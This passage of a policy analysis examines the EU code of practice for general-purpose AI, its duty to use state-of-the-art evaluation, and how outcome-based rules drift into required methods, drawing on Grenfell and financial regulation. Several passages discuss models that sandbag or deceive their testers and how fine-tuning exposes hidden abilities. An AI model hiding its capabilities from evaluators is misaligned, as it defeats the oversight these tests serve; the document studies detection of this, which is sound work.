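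Stronger checking takes time. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reports that 4,697 residential blocks were under monitoring for possible cladding work and that the regulator was taking 33 weeks to approve applications. But the average wait for new buildings has fallen by 15 weeks since June 2025, according to the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026).

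The inquiry also recommended that every section of the guidance warn that following it will not necessarily satisfy the law. That recommendation was still in progress in May 2026. The warning could also slightly help new methods. Designers who couldn't rely on the guidance alone would need evidence for a familiar wall design as well as an unfamiliar one, so choosing the unfamiliar one would involve less extra work, mostly because the familiar one would take more.

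## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and its duty to use the state of the art

The Grenfell inquiry wanted English building guidance to warn that following it will not necessarily satisfy the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has had a similar warning from the start. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues call the code a guide to demonstrating compliance with the AI Act but add that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Commission appointed them as independent experts to write the code's Safety and Security chapter, which it published on 10 July 2025. The chapter fills in the details of Article 55 of the act.

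### Who has to comply

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do widespread harm in the EU. Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the four duties of these models' providers:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing
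- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware

Amendments to the act in July 2026 did not change these duties. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the amended text, the law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model itself and change the threshold.

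The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urge the Commission to update it. The number of companies affects what the text can reasonably demand, because a duty to use the state of the art suits a company with a large safety team much better than the two-hundredth company to train a model of that size.

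### What signing does

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, though the safety chapter applies only to those with the most advanced models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and it promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to the code, according to its *General FAQ*.

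CSET (2025) calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on the code "to demonstrate compliance". The code's legal weight is therefore close to that of England's Approved Documents, where following the guidance only tends to show that a builder has complied. A harmonised standard would be closer to Australia's approved provisions, at least for the duties it covered.

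A company that doesn't sign still has all four duties. Like the sawmill with the light curtain, it may use its own method, but it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to explain how it meets each duty and show why that is enough. CSET expects the code to indicate how much depth and rigour the Commission will want from such a company. A cautious non-signatory would probably compare its practice with the chapter measure by measure and explain every difference.

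The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

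### The designs in one chapter

The chapter uses every kind of requirement that this field has to offer, often in neighbouring clauses.

| Part of the chapter | What the developer must do | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 3.2 to 3.4, Appendix 3 | Use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate the model and to model and estimate its risks | State-of-the-art duty |
| Measures 4.1 and 4.2 | Set and justify its own risk limits, and proceed only within them | Management-based |
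| Measure 5.1 | Have appropriate safeguards that are robust enough under attack | Outcome-based and vague, with methods as examples |
| Measure 6.2, Appendix 4 | Use listed security measures, or others that achieve the same objectives | Method-prescriptive, with an equivalence clause |
| Measure 8.1 | Make named parts of the company responsible for risk | Management-based, with a deemed-to-comply route |

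Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. It lists possible methods, such as benchmarks, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. Cedar, the trained sandbagger, is a model organism. The developer must also do some open-ended testing to look for behaviour it didn't expect.

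Appendix 3.2 sets the same standard for elicitation. The developer's techniques must minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. Suggested techniques include fine-tuning, prompt engineering and extra tools. The developer must also elicit capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse the model, a minimum that doesn't depend on the latest research. If criminals could fine-tune a model through a public service, a developer that tested it only with prompts would not meet this minimum, even if its prompts were up to date.

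Measures 3.3 and 3.4 extend the duty to risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to harm, and to estimating how likely and severe that harm is. But Measure 3.4 allows estimates as coarse as "moderate" or "critical", so a developer could use a sophisticated method and report only one word, which would give a reviewer very little to check.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators need enough time, computing power and access, including access to the model's internal activations where appropriate. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. In 20 days, three evaluators working eight hours a day would have 480 person-hours, twice what the British contest gave its blue team for five models. Because the figure is only an example, a developer can justify ten days for a familiar test. However, 20 days could also become a standard allowance,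 even for an unfamiliar test that needs sixty.

The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sets no acceptable level for any of them. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, decides which are acceptable, and explains why. It must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and other factors. Measure 4.2 bars signatories from proceeding with a model whose risks they have found unacceptable.

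The developer's own limit therefore binds it, much as a company's framework does under SB 53. CSET argues that fixing the limits in advance stops a company from adjusting them to suit a release. That seems too strong, because Measure 1.3 lets a developer update its framework. The developer must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally. The office would notice a looser limit but would still have to argue that the limit was wrong.

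Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. It lists methods only as examples, including filtering training data, monitoring answers and restricting access to vetted users. Another example, techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", is still mostly a research ambition for large language models. Like the mention of machine unlearning in China's standard, listing it places no burden on anyone and might bring it to a developer's attention.

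The chapter is much more specific about security. The developer first sets a goal that specifies which attackers it wants to stop. These must include outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This outcome is unusually precise but expensive to test. If one such team tried and failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on a similar team's chance of success would still be as high as 95%. Ten failed attempts would lower the bound to 26%, but could cost up to €10 million.

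Appendix 4 therefore adds methods, pairing each objective with a measure. For example, one measure against theft of a stored model is to encrypt it with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to hold secrets. Under Measure 6.2, a developer may depart from a listed measure if its alternative achieves the same objective. A developer that keeps its keys on other secure hardware explains how that hardware keeps intruders out in its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office for each model. Under the 2024 Chinese standard, such a substitute would have counted as "does not conform". The EU code allows it, but only developers that depart from the listed measure have to write an explanation.

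The difference between the security and evaluation clauses is sensible. Encryption and access control are mature enough to prescribe, but nobody could have written an equally reliable list of tests for sandbagging in 2025.

**Responsibility.** Measure 8.1 has its own deemed-to-comply route. A company normally complies if, for example, a board committee oversees risk and the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or products. The European Commission has since published an interpretation with a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

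### Beyond best practice

The code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time. A provider may use something more innovative than the state of the art.

Under this definition, a method that several developers already use routinely is best practice, and the state of the art is more advanced than that. The duty can therefore include a method that no company has adopted yet. A rule must be able to do this if it is to get new methods adopted for the first time as well as spread those already in use.

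Taken literally, the definition could also require developers to use a method that doesn't exist. If every developer adopted the best known elicitation method, that method would become best practice, and the state of the art would have to go beyond it. The AI Office presumably won't penalise anyone for failing to meet such a requirement. It makes more sense to treat the best methods known from research as the standard and accept that industry practice sometimes catches up with them.

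Article 55 creates another difficulty by calling for *standardised* protocols that reflect the state of the art. Standardisation takes time, and a method published last month will rarely have gone through it. The code's evaluation clauses drop the word "standardised", which is probably better for safety research but leaves the reviewer without an agreed protocol to check against.

The chapter doesn't always require the state of the art. Safeguards need only be "appropriate", and the glossary allows a developer to meet that standard with best practice. According to Recital (a), however, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A simple test could do this for a model that plainly can't help with weapons, but few methods could for a frontier model.

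### Who decides that a paper has moved the front

According to Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, neither the act nor the code specifies who decides what counts as state of the art or how to settle a disagreement. In practice, the developer decides first. Measure 10.1 requires it to keep a justification for any best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method it relies on. The AI Office can ask for that justification, disagree with it, and run its own evaluation. The EU's courts could review any resulting fine.

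The record under Measure 10.1 covers the methods a developer chose. It doesn't expressly cover the methods the developer rejected, so a developer could have a complete record without ever having heard of a new paper.

Eder and colleagues want experts outside the companies to have more influence. They argue that a claim that a method is state of the art should rest on scientific scrutiny. They propose three criteria: developers must be able to use the method, its burden must be proportionate to its benefit, and outsiders must be able to check it. Anyone could submit evidence, and the AI Office would decide, with help from the act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Future Society, a think tank that helped write the memo, also describes a register of current methods, with restricted access to sensitive details.

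*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* is a good test case because it appeared after the code. An official might have to decide whether fine-tuning a model on a worked answer, as Taylor and colleagues did, is now state of the art for detecting hidden abilities.

- **Can developers use it?** Mostly. The techniques are ordinary, though open-ended tasks may have no correct answer to train on.
- **Is the burden proportionate?** Probably, for tests of weapons capabilities. The method exposed Cedar, and its false alarm over Baobab matters less when the developer only needs an estimate of ability.
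- **Can outsiders check it?** This is the weakest point. The paper describes the procedure, but the evidence comes from a single contest, so an independent replication would help most.

An official could reasonably conclude that state-of-the-art elicitation includes some fine-tuning, since Appendix 3.2 already suggests it, without deciding whether fine-tuning on one worked answer is the right method. A developer that ran only a transcript audit would then need to explain why it had used no training. It could answer that today's models are unlikely to evade basic monitoring, but it would have to justify that claim again as models improve.

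Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 shows that a developer can publicly describe a check, in this case a black-box audit for sandbagging, without comparing it with the newest published method. The card doesn't show whether Anthropic complied with the code, because the Model Report that goes to the AI Office can contain more, and other parts of the card describe other kinds of elicitation.

A paper can also affect a model that is already on sale. Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. One listed example is a material improvement in evaluation methods.

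In the invented safety case, a model scored 22% on a biological-weapons test with a limit of 40%. Suppose the developer had relied on a transcript audit alone. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score by 35 points in the British contest, and a similar gain would take the developer's model to 57%. The developer could still argue that its model isn't like Oak, but it could no longer treat the gap between 22% and 40% as a comfortable margin without saying why. This clause connects research with practice most directly because it gives the developer a reason to rerun an old test when the science improves, though that depends on somebody noticing the paper.

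The code's drafters wrote in a July 2025 statement that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit and a safety team of 100. Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. The office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is meant to keep the code's application consistent. If that taskforce became the main place for deciding what counts as state of the art, the standard could easily revert to what its members already do.

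### Rewards for a better method

In recital (f), on innovation, the signatories recognise that if a developer can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, its method advances the state of the art and deserves consideration for wider use. A company that finds a test as good as the usual one at half the cost can therefore argue that it has met the duty without also running the usual one.

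The recital is less useful for justifying a method that is safer but more expensive. Fine-tuning on worked answers probably catches more than a transcript audit does, but it takes more staff time, so it isn't obviously more efficient. The case for requiring such methods has to rest on the state-of-the-art duty itself. Recitals only guide how people interpret the commitments, so a developer can't rely on recital (f) as a guaranteed exemption.

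The duty can both encourage and discourage developers from publishing expensive tests. A company that already uses such a test has a reason to publish it and have it recognised, since its competitors would then have to match it. That reduces the disadvantage of moving first. But a company that has discovered an expensive test and doesn't want to run it on every model has a reason not to publish it, because publication could raise the state of the art that every company must meet, itself included. Research from outside the companies, like the British contest, avoids the second problem, which is a good reason to let anyone submit evidence, as Eder and colleagues propose.

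The chapter also exempts developers from using independent external evaluators and updating their reports every six months for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer must know it well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different way for harm to occur, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk.

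This clearly helps research uptake, because a developer needn't spend its best evaluators' time on a small, cheap version of a model it has already assessed. But the comparison can also make developers reluctant to adopt a new test. In an invented example, a reference model scored 22% last year and a new model gets the same score on the same test. The developer then adopts better elicitation, and the new model scores 30%. The two models may be equally capable, but the developer can't show this until it retests the old model with the same method. It could have avoided that extra work by keeping the old method.

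A sandbagging model could also look safer than it is by scoring no higher than the reference model. The chapter partly addresses this problem by obliging developers to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation. The most capable new models rarely qualify for the lighter treatment, since they usually outscore their predecessors.

### Too rigid, or a record of current habits

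While the experts were writing the code, companies objected that the drafts would lock in practices that were changing quickly. Meta said the final text created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

The lock-in objection assumes that safety practice changes quickly, that the code names particular practices, and that developers can't easily depart from them. Safety practice does change quickly, but the final text names particular practices only in places, and developers can easily depart from most of those. They can replace any of the named security techniques, and the methods named for evaluation and safeguards are only examples.

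The objection is stronger against the chapter's structure. For the four named risks, Measure 4.1 requires tiers defined by model capabilities. Developers may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies, but they may not use them in place of capabilities, as they can for other risks. If researchers came to think that loss of control depends mainly on a model's tendencies and that capability tiers are a poor guide to it, signatories would still have to define those tiers. No equivalence clause covers this requirement or the reporting duties. This has done little harm so far, because capabilities remain a reasonable starting point, but it fixes the scientific basis for the tiers, which the code leaves open for other risks.

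The opposite criticism is that the text mostly records what leading firms were already doing. If so, signing would change little at those firms, and "state of the art" would mostly mean their existing practice. CSET disagrees, finding that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. It cites assessments in which almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk, and a report that fewer than half of the firms reviewed described substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

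The Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation duty in Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers reported about one model each. The comparison helps to show where each side is right.

| Developer and model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompts revised after studying failures, extra tools, longer reasoning, versions trained not to refuse |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts at some cyber tasks, extra tools, custom training |
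| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts at cyber tasks, software that lets the model act and reflect, varied prompts |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

The examples in Appendix 3.2 are close to what the top three companies already do, but they would be new for the other five, judging by what those companies have published. One of the five, xAI, has signed this chapter. Companies may do more than they report, and even the fuller reports have gaps. OpenAI's, for example, didn't specify which tests used its custom training. The comparison also covers only one appendix, so it doesn't show how much of the whole chapter was new.

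Even a code that only recorded the leading developers' elicitation practice could bring several other developers up to that standard. To get the leaders to improve, the AI Office would have to enforce the words "at least state-of-the-art" and judge particular methods inadequate. Other clauses give the office less basis for doing so. Martino Lena argues that it is enforcing definitions that companies partly set for themselves, and an open letter that Uuk describes warns that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results.

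Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether leading developers have changed their methods. A developer gives the AI Office its full Model Report but has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If Anthropic or OpenAI replaced a transcript audit with fine-tuning because of Article 55, the change might appear in a confidential changelog long before it appeared in a system card.

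## Why outcome-based rules come to be applied as required methods

Drift is the process by which people come to apply an outcome-based rule as if it required particular methods. For example, the EU code mentions allowing 20 days for an evaluation and running a certain kind of fine-tuning, but only as examples. In a few years every signatory might do exactly these things, and AI Office staff might question anyone who did something else. Drift can also affect management-based and state-of-the-art duties, which make up much of the code.

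When a legislature deliberately makes a method compulsory, somebody has at least considered whether the method is good enough. That may not have happened if an outcome-based rule gradually came to be applied as a required method, and nobody then has the job of replacing the method later.

### Six causes of drift

**Firms want certainty.** A developer that must avoid underestimating its model's abilities can't know in advance what the AI Office will accept. Suppose its turnover is €10 billion a year, so the maximum fine is €300 million. If it thinks switching from a familiar elicitation method to a new one raises the chance of that fine by one percentage point, the switch has an expected cost of €3 million. The new method would have to be worth more than that to the company, even if it were clearly better at finding hidden abilities.

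A conscientious regulator answers a developer's question by describing something that was good enough before, because replying "it depends" isn't much help. Other developers then hear about the example without the circumstances that made it adequate.

**Evaluators sell a fixed service.** Suppose a test costs €500,000 to develop and €50,000 to run. An evaluator with ten clients can break even by charging each €100,000, but a new test for one client would cost €550,000. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on who should count as a qualified evaluator. Strict qualifications would keep out incompetent evaluators, but they could leave a few firms selling the same tests to everyone.

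**Templates determine what developers report.** Developers do the work needed to complete a form, and a finding that has no place on the form may never reach the reviewer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents published test results in a common format, warns that such a format can entrench its designers' view of what a complete evaluation includes. It adds that developers may treat a completed card as proof of a good evaluation, although it shows only that the documentation is complete.

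**Early enforcement decisions become precedents.** Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. These questions don't require any particular method. But if the Commission accepts one company's changes as adequate, other companies will have good reason to make the same ones.

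**Firms copy one another's tests.** A regulator is unlikely to single out a company whose tests match everyone else's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI as reusing an evaluation setting from Anthropic. Copying quickly spreads both good and weak tests.

Offering less guidance would not prevent a regulator's outcome-based rules from being applied as required methods. Developers would have fewer examples to follow, but they would also be less certain of what the regulator wanted and would rely more on evaluators and on each other.

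### Black's paradoxes

The law professor Julia Black described several of these mechanisms in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), which examines the shift from detailed rules towards broad principles at the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. Black identifies seven paradoxes in principles-based regulation, three of which help to explain drift.

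The interpretive paradox is that regulators can apply a generally worded principle as a precise rule. AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, had no written rule on what proportion of its shares a company must offer to the public, but the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%. AIM's regular participants knew this, but a newcomer could not have learned it from the rules. Regulators develop such habits because a fixed interpretation saves staff from thinking through every case and helps them treat firms consistently.

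Freedom to choose a method can lead firms to behave cautiously and alike, an effect called the compliance paradox. For example, one FSA principle required firms to treat customers fairly. The FSA set six goals, such as suitable advice, and let firms devise their own systems for reaching them. It also published examples of good and poor practice, and consultants sold similar systems to many firms. Black mentions anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in which firms bought the latest and most expensive models. If that is right, the drift toward required methods helped spread new ones quickly, though nobody yet knew whether they reduced mis-selling.

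The enforcement paradox is that principles need enforcement to be credible, but too much enforcement destroys them, because firms punished for every mistake demand detailed rules to protect themselves. The earlier calculation shows why heavy fines have this effect. The extra one-percentage-point risk would cost the developer €3 million under the larger fine, but €150,000 if the maximum fine were €15 million. The EU's heavy fines give developers a reason to take Article 55 seriously, but they also make an unfamiliar method more expensive to try.

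Black's account is convincing on how drift happens but can't show how often, because it relies on examples. Black acknowledges that there was no detailed research on how firms had implemented the fairness principle. *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) describes how the financial crisis then badly damaged the reputation of this approach. The government replaced the FSA in 2013, so the agency's experiment with this approach offers little evidence about the long run.

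### How firms' own structures become evidence of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when firms' interpretations of a law reach the courts. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but left employers to decide how to prevent it. Edelman's theory, called legal endogeneity, describes what followed:

1. Employers created anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and similar structures, partly to show that they took the law seriously.
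2. Lawyers and personnel managers spread these structures until they seemed a normal part of a well-run company.
3. Employers' lawyers cited them in court as evidence of fair treatment.
4. Judges began to infer from a structure's existence that the employer had not discriminated, without checking whether the structure worked.

The regulated firms had then helped to decide what compliance meant.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to these structures more over time, though by the 1990s employers also had more structures to cite. Judges were more likely to defer when the person suing had little power and when the ruling depended on something nobody could observe directly. The second condition is worrying for AI, because a reviewer can't directly observe whether a model is hiding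 an ability.

Krieger, Best and Edelman, in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015), found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on structures such as grievance procedures without examining them. This doesn't prove that the reliance caused the wins, since a judge who already favoured the employer might have mentioned its grievance procedure to justify the decision.

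In AI, the equivalent of a grievance procedure would be a developer's own safety framework or test. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) urges governments to build on standards and practices already emerging in industry, while keeping authority over the requirements. This is reasonable because much of the expertise is in industry, but regulators could come to expect whatever a company already does unless officials first check that the practices work.

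### The checklist for risk responsibility

Measure 8.1 of the EU code requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret this measure and the next two. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the one most in need of clarification. It analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to make recommendations, including a detailed checklist.

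The checklist could become compulsory in practice without anyone intending it. Suppose one item is a permanent assurance team, but a developer instead brings in staff from other projects to review each model.

1. The developer's compliance officer compares its arrangements with the checklist and finds no permanent team.
2. The officer writes a justification, and the company's lawyers spend a week on it.
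3. An AI Office official who has the same checklist notices the gap and asks about it.
4. After a second round of questions, the developer decides that a permanent team would be less trouble.
5. A consultant who worked on the case tells the next client that the AI Office requires one.

Nobody in this story behaves unreasonably, and the permanent team might even be better. But nobody has compared the two arrangements.

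The checklist is only weeks old, so it is too early to expect evidence of this. Even if it happened, it would probably do little harm to safety research, because methods for organising a company improve slowly. A checklist for detecting sandbagging would worry me more, because detection methods are still changing quickly.

### The template for fundamental rights assessments

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require some organisations that use high-risk AI, such as banks that score credit applications, to assess its impact on fundamental rights before they start using it. On 16 November 2026 the AI Office released a draft questionnaire for these assessments. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that organisations will have to use the final version and notify the authorities of the results.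 The consultation closes on 15 January 2027, and volunteers will test the draft on their own systems.

The legislature required the AI Office to write the template (Article 27(5)), and the draft follows the list of contents in Article 27(1), so the template isn't drift in the strict sense. But a compulsory form can still cause drift in the methods people use to fill it in.

Other methods already exist. Mantelero (2026) sets out one that includes planning, risk analysis and public participation in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note that is expressly not official guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that Catalonia's data protection authority has released free software that rates four risk indicators for each right affected.

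A bank could use the Catalan software and then transfer its conclusions to the EU form. If the software produced a finding that matched no question on the form, the bank would have to find somewhere to put it. Many organisations will probably skip this extra work and complete only the official form, especially since the Commission plans to automate it. That would still be progress for a bank that has never assessed its effect on people's rights, but a bank that already does more than the form requires is likely to cut back.

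### Is there already an expected set of AI tests?

El Filali and Bedar found that EU and American rules require or recommend evaluation without naming benchmarks. Even so, some tests appear repeatedly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes xAI's choice of five: VCT on virology, BioLP-bench on laboratory protocols, WMDP on hazardous knowledge, Cybench on cybersecurity and MASK on honesty. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2026), which assesses a Meta coding model, cites at least three of these: VCT, BioLP-bench and Cybench.

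This is the best candidate for an expected suite, but it is weak evidence of drift. The tests are public, so developers could have chosen them for convenience without thinking about a regulator. Developers' biological evaluations still differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026). This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that drift has settled which methods developers use.

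Tests of AI agents are fragmented too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the safety rankings from four benchmarks and found that they agreed no better than chance, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Public benchmarks may also matter less inside companies than their prominence suggests. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers. Those in industry said their internal evaluations used red-teaming, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five people can't represent an industry, but their accounts suggest that drift could affect compliance documents more than engineering, since a company could run the expected benchmarks for the regulator and base its release decision on something else.

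Some current proposals would make developers' tests more similar. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) maps public benchmarks to the risks in the EU code and publishes the results. If AI Office staff consulted the dashboard regularly, developers would soon care about their scores on it. The project adapts methods for refreshing test questions, which helps when a model has seen the old ones in training. But somebody would still have to revise the list of benchmarks, and Li, Tang and colleagues found no established norms for retiring one.

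### When drift is useful

A developer without research staff can't survey the literature before each release. When a particular test is expected, such a developer has something to run, as small companies did under China's standard. Results would also be easier to compare if more developers used the same tests. If four agent benchmarks rank the same models in unrelated orders, a developer free to choose among them can pick the one that makes its model look safest.

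Inspectors also benefit from precise rules. Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin's argument that such rules work better for firms that neither understand their duties nor want to comply. An inspector can point to the rule and tell the firm what to do, without the two first having to agree on what a principle means.

A regulator can keep these benefits and still enforce the open duty, which nearly disappeared for builders who treated the guidance as the rule before Grenfell. The FSA enforced such a duty in 2005, after traders at Citigroup sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The traders had broken no specific rule, but the FSA fined the bank £4 million for breaching two broad principles and made it give up £9.96 million in profits. The AI Office could likewise find that a developer had failed to use the state of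 the art even though it had run every expected test.

Familiar structures can therefore be useful if someone still examines them. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, leaves open when symbolic structures might be effective. The court studies suggest that this depends partly on scrutiny, since they mainly examine judges who relied on structures uncritically.

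### Drift in the other direction

Regulators sometimes loosen requirements without changing much in practice. The FSA cut its money-laundering rules to two pages and relied on an industry group's guidance instead. Black notes that the old rules had mostly repeated that guidance or the legislation, so firms may hardly have noticed the change. After China moved its 10,000-keyword minimum to a reference annex, companies still prepared lists of that size.

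In British Columbia, by contrast, the regulator changed how it monitored and enforced the existing rules even though the principles-based securities law that the legislature passed in 2004 never came into force. Comparing legal texts would miss this change and overstate the changes in Britain and China.

The European Commission used to have the power to give a code general validity, which would have extended it beyond its signatories. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that recent amendments deleted this power. Outcome-based rules in the EU's code can still come to be applied as required methods, because this can happen without any formal power.

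### How to detect drift

| What to track | Would suggest drift | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test suites | The same tests everywhere, even after a better one appears | Different tests, or a quick switch to the better one |
| Alternative routes | Fewer developers use them each year | Developers use them and the AI Office accepts the results |
| Reviewers' questions | "Why didn't you run the usual test?" | "Would your test have found the problem?" |
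| Developers' reasons | The regulator expects this method | The method works on this model |

Identical test suites alone would be weak evidence of drift, because developers might all have chosen the best tests available. What developers do after researchers expose a weakness in a test is better evidence. Habit or cost seems a likelier explanation than drift for Anthropic's continued use of transcript audits for sandbagging, because the company was already running them in April 2026, months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

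Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make some of these patterns easier to see. It would list the points where developers make judgement calls, without prescribing what to decide. For example, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes in capability tests, preferring to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one. If every developer disclosed its choice at that point, the AI Office could see which choices were common and which developers were outliers. A sudden move towards OpenAI's choice after an enforcement decision would suggest drift. But the taxonomy would also be a template, so developers might stop thinking about choices it didn't list.

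Meta has not signed the code, so its case will be a useful test of the alternative route. If the Commission accepts Meta's methods on their own evidence, that will be evidence against a drift toward required methods. If Meta has to justify every difference from the code, other companies will probably conclude that signing is easier. So few companies are under these duties that one company changing route would noticeably alter the percentage using each, so its reasons for changing would be better evidence than the percentages.

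## Whether open-ended duties reward stronger methods or the cheapest acceptable ones

A developer free to choose its own method can look for a better test or for the cheapest one a reviewer will accept. Choosing the cheapest, known as minimal sufficient compliance, breaks no rule. Supporters of outcome-based requirements and state-of-the-art duties tend to expect developers to look for better tests, while critics expect them to comply minimally.

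### The two arguments

The case that an open duty makes firms seek better methods has three premises.

1. The developer can't be sure which methods a reviewer will accept. This is plainly true of the EU's duty to use the state of the art.
2. A reviewer is likelier to accept a stronger method. This is open, since a reviewer who has never seen the stronger method may be more comfortable with a weak one.
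3. Rejection costs the developer more than the stronger method does. That depends on the penalty and on how often anyone inspects, and both vary enormously between jurisdictions.

If these hold, the developer buys the stronger method as a kind of insurance.

The case that firms do the least they can also has three premises.

1. Stronger methods cost more. This is usually true, particularly if the cost includes any delay to a release.
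2. The developer gains nothing by exceeding what the reviewer wants. This is true of any duty that a developer simply passes or fails.
3. The developer can tell roughly what the reviewer will accept. This becomes truer as regulators publish examples and decide cases.

A developer in that position chooses the cheapest method that will pass. The best counterargument is that companies have other reasons to test well. For instance, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation", even though elicitation is costly. But a regulator can't count on every developer to do the same.

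### The developer's calculation

Both arguments fit one simple model. The developer picks the method with the lowest expected total cost:

cost of the method + (chance of inspection × chance that the reviewer judges the method inadequate × penalty)

Suppose method A costs €2 million and has a 70% chance of acceptance, while method B costs €5 million and has a 95% chance. The chance of inspection is 10%, and F is the penalty in millions of euros.

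- Method A costs 2 + 0.1 × 0.30 × F, or 2 + 0.03F.
- Method B costs 5 + 0.1 × 0.05 × F, or 5 + 0.005F.

B is cheaper only if 0.025F is more than 3, which means a penalty above €120 million.

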